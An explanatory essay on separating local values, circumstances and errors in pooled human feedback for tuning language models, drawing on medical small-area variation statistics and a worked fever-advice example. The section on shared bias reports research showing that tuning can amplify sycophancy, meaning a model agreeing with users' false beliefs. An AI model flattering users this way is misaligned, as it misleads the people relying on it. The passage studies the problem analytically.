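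A developer can also give each community its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that adjusts the shared model. Federated methods that train local adapters already exist. South's adapter would keep the withdrawn guidance from reaching parents in other districts, but South's own parents would still receive it. Separate models and adapters limit how far a local error spreads, but they can also make it last longer, because South's raters would no longer see better advice from elsewhere in the model's answers.

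### Weighting raters by reliability

Reliability weighting reduces the influence of raters who seem untrustworthy. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α_k for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k (r(A) − r(B))))

A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary formula. At 0, the rater's choices are no better than chance, and training ignores them. At −1, the rater consistently prefers the worse answer, so training treats each choice as evidence for the answer the rater rejected.

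The method learns the trust values and the reward model together. A rater's trust rises when their choices agree with the reward model's current ranking and falls when they conflict with it. At the start, the reward model has no ranking and all raters have equal trust, so the majority determines which ranking the model begins to learn.

In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, but in none of the 200 runs with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones. The comparisons could not have revealed this failure, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged. With ten raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. Hosseini and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots and moving figures, but not on language models.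 They list several methods that estimate raters' reliability for language models, including one that infers a consensus from inconsistent feedback.

If a developer gave each community a trust value, a community that disagreed with the majority on nearly everything would get a value near −1. Training would then treat its preference for home care as evidence for clinic visits, even if the preference came from families' considered wishes. A community that disagreed only about fever would keep most of its trust because its other answers matched the majority's, but the majority would outvote it on fever. Removing outliers has a similar effect, since it discards North, East and South together.

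Agreement with the majority is a poor test of medical judgment. In Britain between the world wars, a method that scored raters by that test might well have rated the enthusiasts for tonsillectomy as more reliable than the doctors who doubted it. Hosseini and colleagues describe an alternative from Czempin and colleagues, which lets a rater's expertise vary with the situation and uses a trusted set of comparisons to choose the final model. This makes the result depend less on the majority, provided someone can establish which comparisons deserve trust.

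### An experiment on disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much different ways of handling disagreement among raters change a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85.3% of cases. The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to tune seven models. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers for toxicity.

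| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority view | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The poor result for unanimous cases may be due partly to a shortage of data, since agreement was so rare. But the amount of data doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. Averaging and using one person's rating both leave one rating per answer, yet averaging reduced toxicity much more. The disagreement evidently contained useful information that the majority vote discarded.

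This experiment scored the models' answers for toxicity, whereas the experiments with Pew data measured how well the models matched the raters, but it still doesn't show which raters were right. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models tuned on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models tuned on men's. Ali and colleagues regard such differences as perspectives worth preserving, and they may be. But an experiment that counts lower toxicity as better cannot establish whether men were overlooking real harm or women were objecting to harmless remarks. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' idea of toxicity is also a chosen standard.

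### When every community shares the bias

All the rules so far need at least one community to differ from the rest. If all twelve districts made South's mistake, their scores would agree, the fairness index would be close to 1, and reliability weighting would rate all twelve as trustworthy.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what a user already believes even when it is false, may be a bias of this kind. Sharma and colleagues found that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how tuning can enlarge that preference. For a prompt containing a false belief, they compare answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it:

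B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

P is the proportion of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If B is positive and the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score. Light tuning then makes these answers more common. With heavier tuning, a few answers with exceptionally high scores can matter more than the average.

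A slight bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they prefer answers that agree with a false belief over answers that correct it 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. Ideal tuning multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty on drift, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.05, agreeing answers gain a factor of e², or about 7.4, over correcting ones. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before tuning would end up agreeing about 65% of the time. A model that almost always gave the correct answer before tuning would change much less.

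Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction with public reward models. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but this result supports its main prediction under more ordinary conditions.

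If every district scores agreeing answers 0.1 higher, the average, minimum and maximum scores are all 0.1 higher too. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. To do that, the developer has to know which beliefs are false, and no pooling rule supplies this information. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception in it. If so, having people outside South rate answers to South's questions would help, but nobody appears to have tested this.

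Sycophancy can also look like pluralism. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model that repeats each user's view will reproduce the range of views in the population. An assistant could match every district's opinions about fever this way without ever correcting a parent.

### What privacy hides

In the two designs by Srewa and colleagues, the server produces the questions and answers and receives a score from each community for each answer. These scores can show that South dislikes the current guidance, and even that South prefers more home care. The server has no access to the raters' comparisons or reasons, and the scores don't show whether the raters consulted any families or whether the local clinic has run out of tests. A community where everyone mildly dislikes an answer can give the same score as one that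 is bitterly split. The scores also don't show how many people they represent, which is needed for partial pooling, a method that pulls estimates based on few data towards the overall average.

The design by Lu and colleagues gives the server more information, because it holds each client's reward model, although the comparisons still stay with the clients. A developer could use South's reward model to score answers to invented cases, changing one detail at a time, such as a child's age or a stiff neck, to find out where South's judgment departs from the current guidance. But Lu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct private data from the model parameters that clients exchange. Their method sends every client's reward model, which consists of such parameters, to all the others, so it may carry a similar risk.

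Communities could run some of these checks themselves and send only the results, which would reveal less about individual raters and patients. But a community that follows withdrawn guidance may not recognise its own mistake. Collecting all the comparisons in one place would not be enough either, because East's and South's would still look much the same.

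## Why feedback alone cannot separate values from mistakes

East and South look alike because a community's score adds several things together, and nobody can work out the parts of a sum from the total alone. A community's departure from the average is

departure = circumstance + value + error + chance

The first three are the kinds of difference already described, and circumstance includes capacity limits. Chance covers which raters took part and how they happened to answer that day.

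North, East and South all have a departure of −30, so for each one the developer has a single equation with four unknowns: error, value, circumstance and chance. South's −30 could be all error. It could also be −20 from error and −10 from value, or −50 from error and +20 from circumstance. Recruiting more raters shrinks the chance term but does not separate the other three. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem either, because each new question adds its own unknowns as well as another equation.

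The parts can also cancel out. A district might have malaria and follow the withdrawn guidance. Malaria would push its raters towards the clinic and the guidance would push them back towards home, so they might be happy with the standard advice. The district would score 80, and the developer would have no reason to investigate.

The average is not a neutral starting point either, because mistakes shift it. In the example, the nine ordinary districts make no mistake but score 10 points above average, and South's mistake accounts for a third of that gap by pulling the average down. If most districts followed the withdrawn guidance, a district with better guidance would be the outlier.

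### Consistency multiplied by reward

Comparisons between answers have the same problem in a different form. Hosseini and colleagues add a trust value for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula. This is a common extension, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the value in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a measure of the rater's reliability or expertise. The value, called consistency here, multiplies the difference in reward between two answers, and the predicted choices depend only on the product. Doubling every reward and halving every rater's consistency therefore leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*.

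If a community's raters choose home care 73% of the time, the product of their reward gap and consistency is 1. That fits both a strong preference applied carelessly (a gap of 4 and a consistency of 0.25) and a slight preference applied very strictly (a gap of 0.25 and a consistency of 4).

Researchers usually handle this problem by making an assumption. Shejole and colleagues, for example, assume that all raters share one set of rewards and differ only in "competency", so they don't need the usual check of asking raters questions with known answers. Under the same assumption, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a developer can recover the rewards and each rater's relative trust value, apart from a constant, a change of scale and a possible reversal of sign. The proof requires a chain of comparisons connecting all the answers and a chain of shared comparisons connecting all the raters, so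 it would not apply if each district rated only its own questions.

A developer could instead assume that all raters are equally consistent and unbiased, and let each community have its own rewards. The table applies both assumptions to invented percentages for a choice between home care and a same-day clinic visit.

| District | Choices for home care | If all districts share one reward | If all raters are equally consistent and unbiased |
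|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary districts | 27% | Consistency of 1 | Prefer the visit by 1 point |
| North | 12% | Consistency of 2 | Prefers the visit by 2 points |
| East | 73% | Consistency of −1 | Prefers home care by 1 point |
| South | 73% | Consistency of −1 | Prefers home care by 1 point |

If a developer assumes that all the communities share one reward, every local value looks like an error. East's raters appear to choose the worse answer on purpose, and North's raters appear exceptionally skilled, when in fact they live with more malaria. If the developer assumes instead that all raters are equally consistent, South's errors are mistaken for values, and its outdated guidance seems to be something its people want. Both columns reproduce the percentages exactly, and more choices of the same kind would not help the developer decide between them.

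Liu and colleagues think statisticians first need to decide whether to estimate an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or something else.

### Habits and missed details

Raters may also lean towards an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds a term for this:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = default + attention × reward gap

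P is the probability of choosing home care, and the reward gap is how much better home care would seem after careful thought. The default includes prior leanings and effects such as the order of the answers. Attention plays the same role as consistency but can vary from question to question.

With attention set to 1, East could have a reward gap of 1 and a default of 0, which add up to 1. South could reach the same total with a reward gap of −1, because its raters would favour the clinic visit if they thought it through, and a default of 2 from years of following the old guidance. Xing proved that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices. Training a larger reward model on more comparisons therefore would not remove this ambiguity.

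Two communities with identical values could end up with different rankings, and so appear to differ locally, only because their raters noticed different things. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair, but a standard reward model that gives the three pairs equal weight ranks B above A.

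An even split among raters is also ambiguous. The two answers may be equally good, or only one may contain a warning about a stiff neck, in a last sentence that most raters miss. A standard reward model gives the two answers about the same score in both cases.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They assume that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer adds nothing. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias:

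planner(reward) = behaviour

Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

When many explanations fit the same behaviour, the usual response is to prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and find three absurd explanations that are very short. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In the second, the person wants to do exactly what they do and is never mistaken. In the third, the person wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than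 these.

Even if a developer rules out all three by hand, simplicity cannot separate a goal from its opposite. The sensible explanation of South is that its raters want children to be safe and trust outdated guidance. The reversed explanation is that they want children to come to harm and their planner works against whatever they want. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the reversed one makes the program longer by little more than two minus signs.

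Opposite goals can both plausibly explain the same decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, because he looks confident, that his hand is even better.

The last part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. They think the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and in which situations. People also disagree about what counts as rational. They cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, which suggests that communities may not agree on which differences are mistakes. But a complicated sensible explanation could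 still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour if people really do act on goals and imperfect reasoning, though the reversed explanation would remain a problem.

### What extra assumptions can do

The theorem concerns an observer who must infer people's preferences from their behaviour, with only simplicity to decide between explanations. It does not show that people have no real preferences or that nobody can discover them. People judge one another's goals and biases all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, which they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that observation alone cannot supply these beliefs.

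It is an open question how many such assumptions a developer would need. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to start interpreting psychology papers and everything else people have written about themselves. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong's example is the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, because its formal structure is very close to that of an ordinary taste.

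Another approach is to assume that people make only certain kinds of error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests treating many biases as reasonable ways to save time and mental effort. On this view, a busy nurse in South might follow a remembered rule because checking for new guidance takes time, and a developer could look for similar errors wherever checking is slow or difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply.

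What a developer can learn from feedback depends heavily on how they assume people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studied people who are still learning to choose well. If the only assumption is that people eventually do about as well as they could have, an observer can work out their preferred action in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the other actions. Under the logistic choice formula, which assumes that people make small mistakes more often than large ones, the observer can also estimate how strong their preferences are, with a known limit on the error.

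### Ratings with no settled view behind them

A rating may also reflect no view at all, in which case it reflects neither a local norm nor a local error. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens when people rate AI models. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. One rater scored this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

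They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 of these involved no real preference and 14 involved one the rater had made up on the spot. Four came from problems with the task, such as careless reading, and one from a genuine but unsettled opinion. They had picked these cases because the scores disagreed, so the proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general.

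Wording also affects ratings. In a second dataset, raters scored how harmful requests to an AI model were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Part of the gap in scores may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. But if unsettled answers lean towards lower scores, they do not belong in the chance term, and adding raters will not average them out. A community with many unsettled raters could then look more permissive than its neighbours without holding more permissive values.

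Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding ratings that reflect no preference, or giving them less weight, but they have not tested whether this produces a better reward model. Their consistency checks would also miss South's problem, because a nurse who has followed the withdrawn guidance for ten years will give the same answer however the question is worded.

### Evidence that could separate the parts

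Some kinds of evidence add new constraints instead of repeating existing ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the reward for an answer as varying around an average, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread. Adding two fixed standards solves the problem. Suppose the reward follows a bell curve, and an answer clears a standard set at 0 about 84% of the time and one set at 1 half the time. Its average and spread must then both be 1. For communities, this would presumably work only if a standard such as "good enough to give a parent" meant the same thing in every district.

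Response times may help too. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters knew the right answers, they could measure each person's consistency directly. It differed sixfold between the most and least consistent people. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference between the bars. Response times gave more, falling from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging medical advice, but rating platforms often record response times already.

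Five other kinds of evidence seem more useful for telling local norms from local errors. That is an inference from medical research and the algebra above.

| Evidence | What it helps to separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat ratings by the same person | Settled views from chance and from answers with no view behind them | Whether a settled view is a mistake |
| The same cases rated in several communities | Differences in judgment from differences in the cases | Whether a difference in judgment is a value or an error |
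| People who move between communities | Habits that people carry with them from the influence of a place | Whether that influence is a good one |
| Outcomes | Skill from threshold, as in research on radiologists | Which outcomes matter most |
| Stated reasons | False beliefs from different priorities | Whether the stated reason is the real one |

For East and South, the first two rows would probably confirm that both districts have a real and stable preference for home care. Stated reasons would be the quickest way to tell the districts apart, if South's raters cited the old guidance and East's talked about what families want. But Armstrong warns that an observer can always treat what people say as just more behaviour, as one might discount a dishonest politician's speech. Taking raters at their word is therefore a normative assumption.

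In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people approve of with what they do, since a bias may affect one more than the other. If nurses in South approved of home care for other people's children but took their own to the clinic, the developer would have good reason to doubt that the ratings expressed a value. If they kept their own children at home too, they might share the families' values or believe the old guidance, and the developer would need to know what happened to the children.

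## Telling real differences from chance

Chance is the only part of a community's departure that a developer can estimate without knowing about medicine or local values. Health-services researchers comparing small areas usually estimate it first. They work out how much the areas' rates would differ if doctors everywhere behaved alike, then see how much variation is left.

Chance can produce surprisingly large gaps. Suppose that in one year, surgeons in four towns of equal size remove the tonsils of 6, 9, 11 and 14 children, an average of 10 per town. The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, but variation at least this large would occur about one year in three even if all four towns had the same underlying rate.

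### Subtracting what chance would produce

McPherson, Wennberg and colleagues (1982), in *Small-Area Variations in the Use of Common Surgical Procedures*, introduced a standard measure of what is left, the systematic component of variation (SCV):

SCV = (1/k) [ Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i² − Σ 1/E_i ]

Here k is the number of areas and O_i is the actual number of operations in area i. E_i is the number expected if people there had the operation at the same rate as everyone else of their age and sex. The first sum measures the variation between areas, and the second is the variation expected from chance. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals the expected count, so the ratio of actual to expected operations has a variance of 1/E_i.

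The table applies the formula to the four towns and to four others that are ten times as large.

| Expected in each town | Actual numbers | Observed variation | Due to chance | SCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 9, 11, 14 | 0.085 | 0.100 | −0.015 |
| 100 | 60, 90, 110, 140 | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.075 |

The rates are in the same proportions in both rows. The small towns vary slightly less than chance alone would produce on average, so chance alone could account for their differences. In the large towns, nearly all the variation is real. The square root of 0.075 is about 0.27, so their true rates typically differ from the average by about 27%.

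For feedback, E_i could be the number of a community's raters who would reject an answer if every community rejected it at the overall rate, but rejections may be too common for the Poisson formula. If raters reject an answer 30% of the time, each community's chance term is 0.7/E_i instead of 1/E_i.

McPherson and colleagues compared seven common operations in parts of Norway, England and New England. Surgeons in New England operated more often, but their rates did not vary more from area to area than in the other two places. Tonsillectomy, hysterectomy, prostate surgery and haemorrhoid surgery varied more than appendix, hernia and gallbladder surgery in most of the comparisons. Variation generally depended more on the operation than on the country. By analogy, a developer should probably calculate the systematic component of variation (SCV) separately for each kind of question, since communities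 may agree about burns but disagree about fever.

### Too few cases, or too many

In *An Empirical Study of Small-Area Variation for ICD-9 Surgical Procedures*, Diehr, Cain and colleagues (1994) estimated how much of the variation in surgery rates between 28 counties in Washington State would typically be due to chance. The answer depends on the number of cases expected in the smallest county and on repeat admissions, because a patient who returns several times adds several cases that are not independent. The study measured repeat admissions with a factor that equals 1 if no patient returns and 4 if every patient is admitted four times.

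| Cases expected in the smallest county | Share due to chance, factor of 1 | Share due to chance, factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27–91% | 59–98% |
| 10 | 4–51% | 13–80% |
| 100 | 0.4–9% | 1–29% |
| 1,000 | 0.03–1% | 0.1–4% |

The low end of each range applies if only one county is that small, and the high end applies if all the counties are. Diehr and colleagues recommend a formal test for chance whenever the expected number of cases in the smallest area is 10 or fewer.

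Many ratings from one person provide less evidence about a community than the same number from different people. If 20 nurses give 2,000 ratings of advice about fever, and each nurse has a settled opinion, the evidence about their district is closer to 20 independent ratings than to 2,000.

With enough data, the test for chance stops being useful. In *Is there much variation in variation?*, Ibáñez, Librero and colleagues (2009) studied 147 areas covering three-quarters of Spain's population. They simulated the case numbers expected if every area had the same underlying rate, and compared these with the real figures. All six procedures and conditions they examined, even hip fracture admissions, varied more than expected by chance.

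Leg amputations varied more than hip fractures, with an SCV of 0.20 compared with 0.07. But the chi-square statistic, a common test for differences beyond chance, was about twice as large for hip fractures because they were nearly five times as common. A developer with millions of ratings would have the same problem. Almost every community would differ significantly from the rest on almost every question, so the size of the difference would be more informative than the test result.

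There is no natural cutoff for large variation. *Practice variation in surgical treatment for lumbar degenerative disc disease*, a study of Dutch back surgery, multiplies the SCV by 100 and calls values from 5 to 10 high variation. Spain's hip fractures would score 7 on this scale, which counts as high.

### Funnel plots

The SCV describes a whole set of areas. To find the unusual ones, researchers often use a funnel plot, which Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, recommended for comparing institutions. Each institution is a point, with its result on the vertical axis and a measure of precision, usually its number of cases, on the horizontal axis. Curved lines on either side of the target show how far chance could easily carry an institution of each size. For a proportion, the lines lie at

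p ± z √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the target or overall proportion and n is the number of cases. *Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?*, which compared English hospital trusts, used limits of about two and three standard deviations, so z is 2 for the inner lines and 3 for the outer ones.

Suppose 30% of all ratings favour home care. For a community with 20 ratings, the inner limits are roughly 10% and 50%. With 2,000 ratings they are 28% and 32%. If 40% of a community's ratings favoured home care, that would be unremarkable with 20 ratings but far outside even the outer limits with 2,000.

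If twelve communities each rate a hundred questions, there are 1,200 points to check. Even if the communities had identical views, chance would put about 60 points outside the inner limits and two or three outside the outer ones. *Discontinuity of psychiatric care for patients with schizophrenia* shows how a few apparent outliers can mislead. Two of its 22 care providers had rates of interrupted care significantly higher than expected, but a test of all 22 together found no more variation than chance could readily produce (p = 0.19).

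The limits for large institutions are so narrow that small differences in patients, which no adjustment fully removes, can put an institution outside them. Statisticians therefore often widen the limits to allow for ordinary variation between institutions. According to *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, the funnel's limits then become nearly parallel.

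Wider limits reduce false alarms but hide some real differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* found signs of systematic differences in death rates among Dutch intensive care units that were all within the limits. A community within the limits may still have a local norm or a local error, so the developer should not record it as agreeing with everyone else.

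### Partial pooling

A funnel plot sorts communities into those inside the limits and those outside, but the developer still needs a score for each one. Partial pooling estimates it by moving the community's own average towards the overall average:

estimate = μ + w(y − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, y is the average of the ratings the community supplied, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A low weight loses part of any real difference, while a high weight keeps more of the chance variation. Across communities, the expected squared error is

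(1 − w)² τ² + w² σ²/n

where τ² is the variance between the communities' true scores, σ² is the variance between ratings within a community, and n is its number of ratings. The error is smallest when

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The weight on a community's own average is therefore the variance between communities, divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance.

Suppose that true scores typically differ from the average of 70 by 10 points, so τ² is 100, and that ratings within a community have a standard deviation of 30, so σ² is 900. One community's ratings average 40.

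| Number of ratings | Sampling variance | Weight on own average | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 0.69 | 49 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.996 | 40 |

With 20 ratings each, partial pooling reduces the expected squared error across communities from 45 to 31. But if North's true score is 40, pooling raises North's expected squared error from 45 to 108, and the typical error grows from about 7 points to about 10. Pooling treats each community as probably fairly ordinary, which makes estimates more accurate for most communities but less accurate for a small community with a real and unusual norm.

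The developer can remedy this by collecting more ratings from small communities. About 170 independent ratings from North would raise the weight on its own average to 0.95. If the developer knew which other districts had malaria, it could also pull North's estimate towards their average instead of the overall one.

Partial pooling also changes which communities seem unusual. Small communities tend to appear at both ends of a ranking of raw averages, because chance affects their averages most. After pooling, large communities tend to take their place, because pooling pulls the small ones towards the middle. The developer should therefore keep each community's raw average and number of ratings alongside the pooled estimate.

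### Where the variation enters

A real difference can arise at any of several stages. In the Dutch study of varicose veins, regions differed much more in the chance of a first visit to a specialist than in the chance of treatment after that visit. Schippa and colleagues also measured the chance of treatment among all the insurer's clients and found a regional spread of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 for first visits. The specialists' decisions therefore partly offset the regional differences in first visits.

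Rare events vary more by chance, so chance could explain part of the gap between the stages. The analysis of first visits covered about 516,000 people, a tenth of the insurer's clients, in 90 postal regions. If these people were typical of all clients, an average region had around 25 first visits, and chance alone would give a spread of about 0.2. Spreads combine as squares, so removing the chance part from 0.87 leaves about 0.85. The correction would be larger if some regions had very few clients, because the measure counts every region equally. Schippa and colleagues suggest partial pooling for estimates from small regions.

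They could not determine how much of the early variation came from family doctors and how much from patients' willingness to seek help. Adjusting for age, sex, income and similar factors hardly changed the spread in first visits, but those factors were crude measures of what patients needed or wanted.

A developer could measure how much communities differ at each stage of their feedback, from who asks about fever to how raters judge the answers. If most of the variation arose before anyone rated an answer, retraining the raters would do little to reduce it.

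### Disagreement about the same answer

Partial pooling requires an estimate of how much raters within a community differ, and two recent studies suggest that they differ a lot on medical advice. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each, a physician decided whether a model's answer to a health question met one of 34 criteria, on matters such as emergency referrals. The researchers divided the variance in these yes-or-no judgments into three parts.

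| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% reflects physicians who were generally stricter or more lenient than others. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, which suggests that filtering out outlying raters may not help much.

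Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgments, but it must also include differences between the answers themselves, because the physicians agreed that some answers met their criterion and that others did not. Pairs of physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up roughly 60% of it, which is still far more than the physicians' general strictness can explain.

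For part of the dataset, other physicians had separately recorded whether each question involved uncertainty. Some uncertainty was reducible, meaning the question left out context or was ambiguous, and some reflected genuine medical ambiguity.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
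| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect on disagreement, though the confidence interval ran from 18% lower odds of disagreement to 25% higher. Together, the categories explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

When many communities give feedback, missing context may cause consistent differences between them as well as noise. If a question about fever doesn't mention where the child lives, raters in North may assume a place with malaria and raters elsewhere a place without it. Their answers would then differ consistently, and the difference would pass every test for chance. Adding the location to the question might remove the difference. HealthBench cannot show how often this happens, because Borgohain and Mariathas did not compare regions.

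The data have other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so most disagreements had no majority. No physician judged the same case twice, which makes it impossible to tell a settled but unusual view from a passing lapse. The small share for individual physicians also doesn't rule out large differences between communities on particular subjects. A physician from South who differed from everyone else only on fever would hardly affect that figure.

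Physicians differ even more when they write answers themselves. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), three clinicians replied to the same 40 partly synthetic patient messages. A language model then compared the replies sentence by sentence to estimate how much editing a clinician would save by using a colleague's reply as a draft. On average, a colleague's reply would have saved only 24% of the editing, about the same as the best commercial model's drafts (26%).

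Agreement was higher on general themes, such as whether to express empathy or ask about symptoms, with a score of 0.62 out of 1, but close to zero on whether to include a backup plan in case the patient got worse. Some clinicians told Seegmiller and colleagues that such plans burden patients more than they help. Two different replies can both be good, so a score of 24% doesn't mean that the clinicians disagreed about three-quarters of the medical content. But the messages came from one hospital system, and if colleagues there differ this much, a score based on two or three raters may reflect those raters more than their community.

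### Real differences that still need explaining

If North, East and South each had 2,000 independent ratings with the spread assumed above, their scores of 40 would each lie about 45 standard errors below the average, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. This screen can show that a difference is real, but not whether it is justified.

Medical atlases map how often people in different places receive a treatment. *From data to practice change* (Levesque and Sutherland, 2022) notes that many leave readers to decide whether the variation is unwarranted. For example, Australia's first national atlas reported average hospital stays for older stroke patients that ranged from 4.2 to 17.5 days. It did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so readers could not tell whether the long stays reflected poor care or sicker patients.

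## Adjusting for local circumstances

A fair comparison of Australian stroke care would ask how long each area's patients would have stayed if hospitals everywhere treated similar patients alike. Case-mix adjustment is the usual way to estimate this. A researcher sorts patients into groups by characteristics such as age and severity, works out the average result for each group across all areas, and predicts each area's result from its own mix of patients:

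expected result = Σ s_g m_g

Here s_g is the share of the area's patients who belong to group g, and m_g is the average result for that group across all areas. Case mix explains the difference between the expected result and the overall average. The difference between the observed and expected results needs another explanation. If there are too many characteristics for separate groups, researchers predict the expected result with a regression model.

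*Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that Medicare uses to set payments. Each person gets a risk score based on basic demographics and the diagnoses in their past insurance claims. A score of 1 predicts average spending, and 1.1 predicts spending 10% above average. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with higher scores, so that insurers don't lose money by covering sicker people.

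### Malaria in North

The same calculation can be applied to North's score of 40. Suppose each rater judges the advice as it would apply to the children they usually see, and the developer has a reliable map of malaria. Across all twelve districts, one-sixth of the ratings come from places where malaria is common. Those ratings average 45 and the others average 75, which gives the overall average of 70. In North, two-thirds of the ratings come from such places, so its expected score is ⅔ × 45 + ⅓ × 75, or 55.

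| Part of North's departure | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by malaria | 55 − 70 | −15 |
| Not explained by malaria | 40 − 55 | −15 |
| Total | 40 − 70 | −30 |

Malaria accounts for half of the departure. The unexplained half could come from another circumstance, such as a road that floods at night, or from parents' wishes, or from an exaggerated fear of malaria.

The expected score of 55 is only what raters in similar places typically give, so widespread mistakes can shift it just as they shift the overall average.

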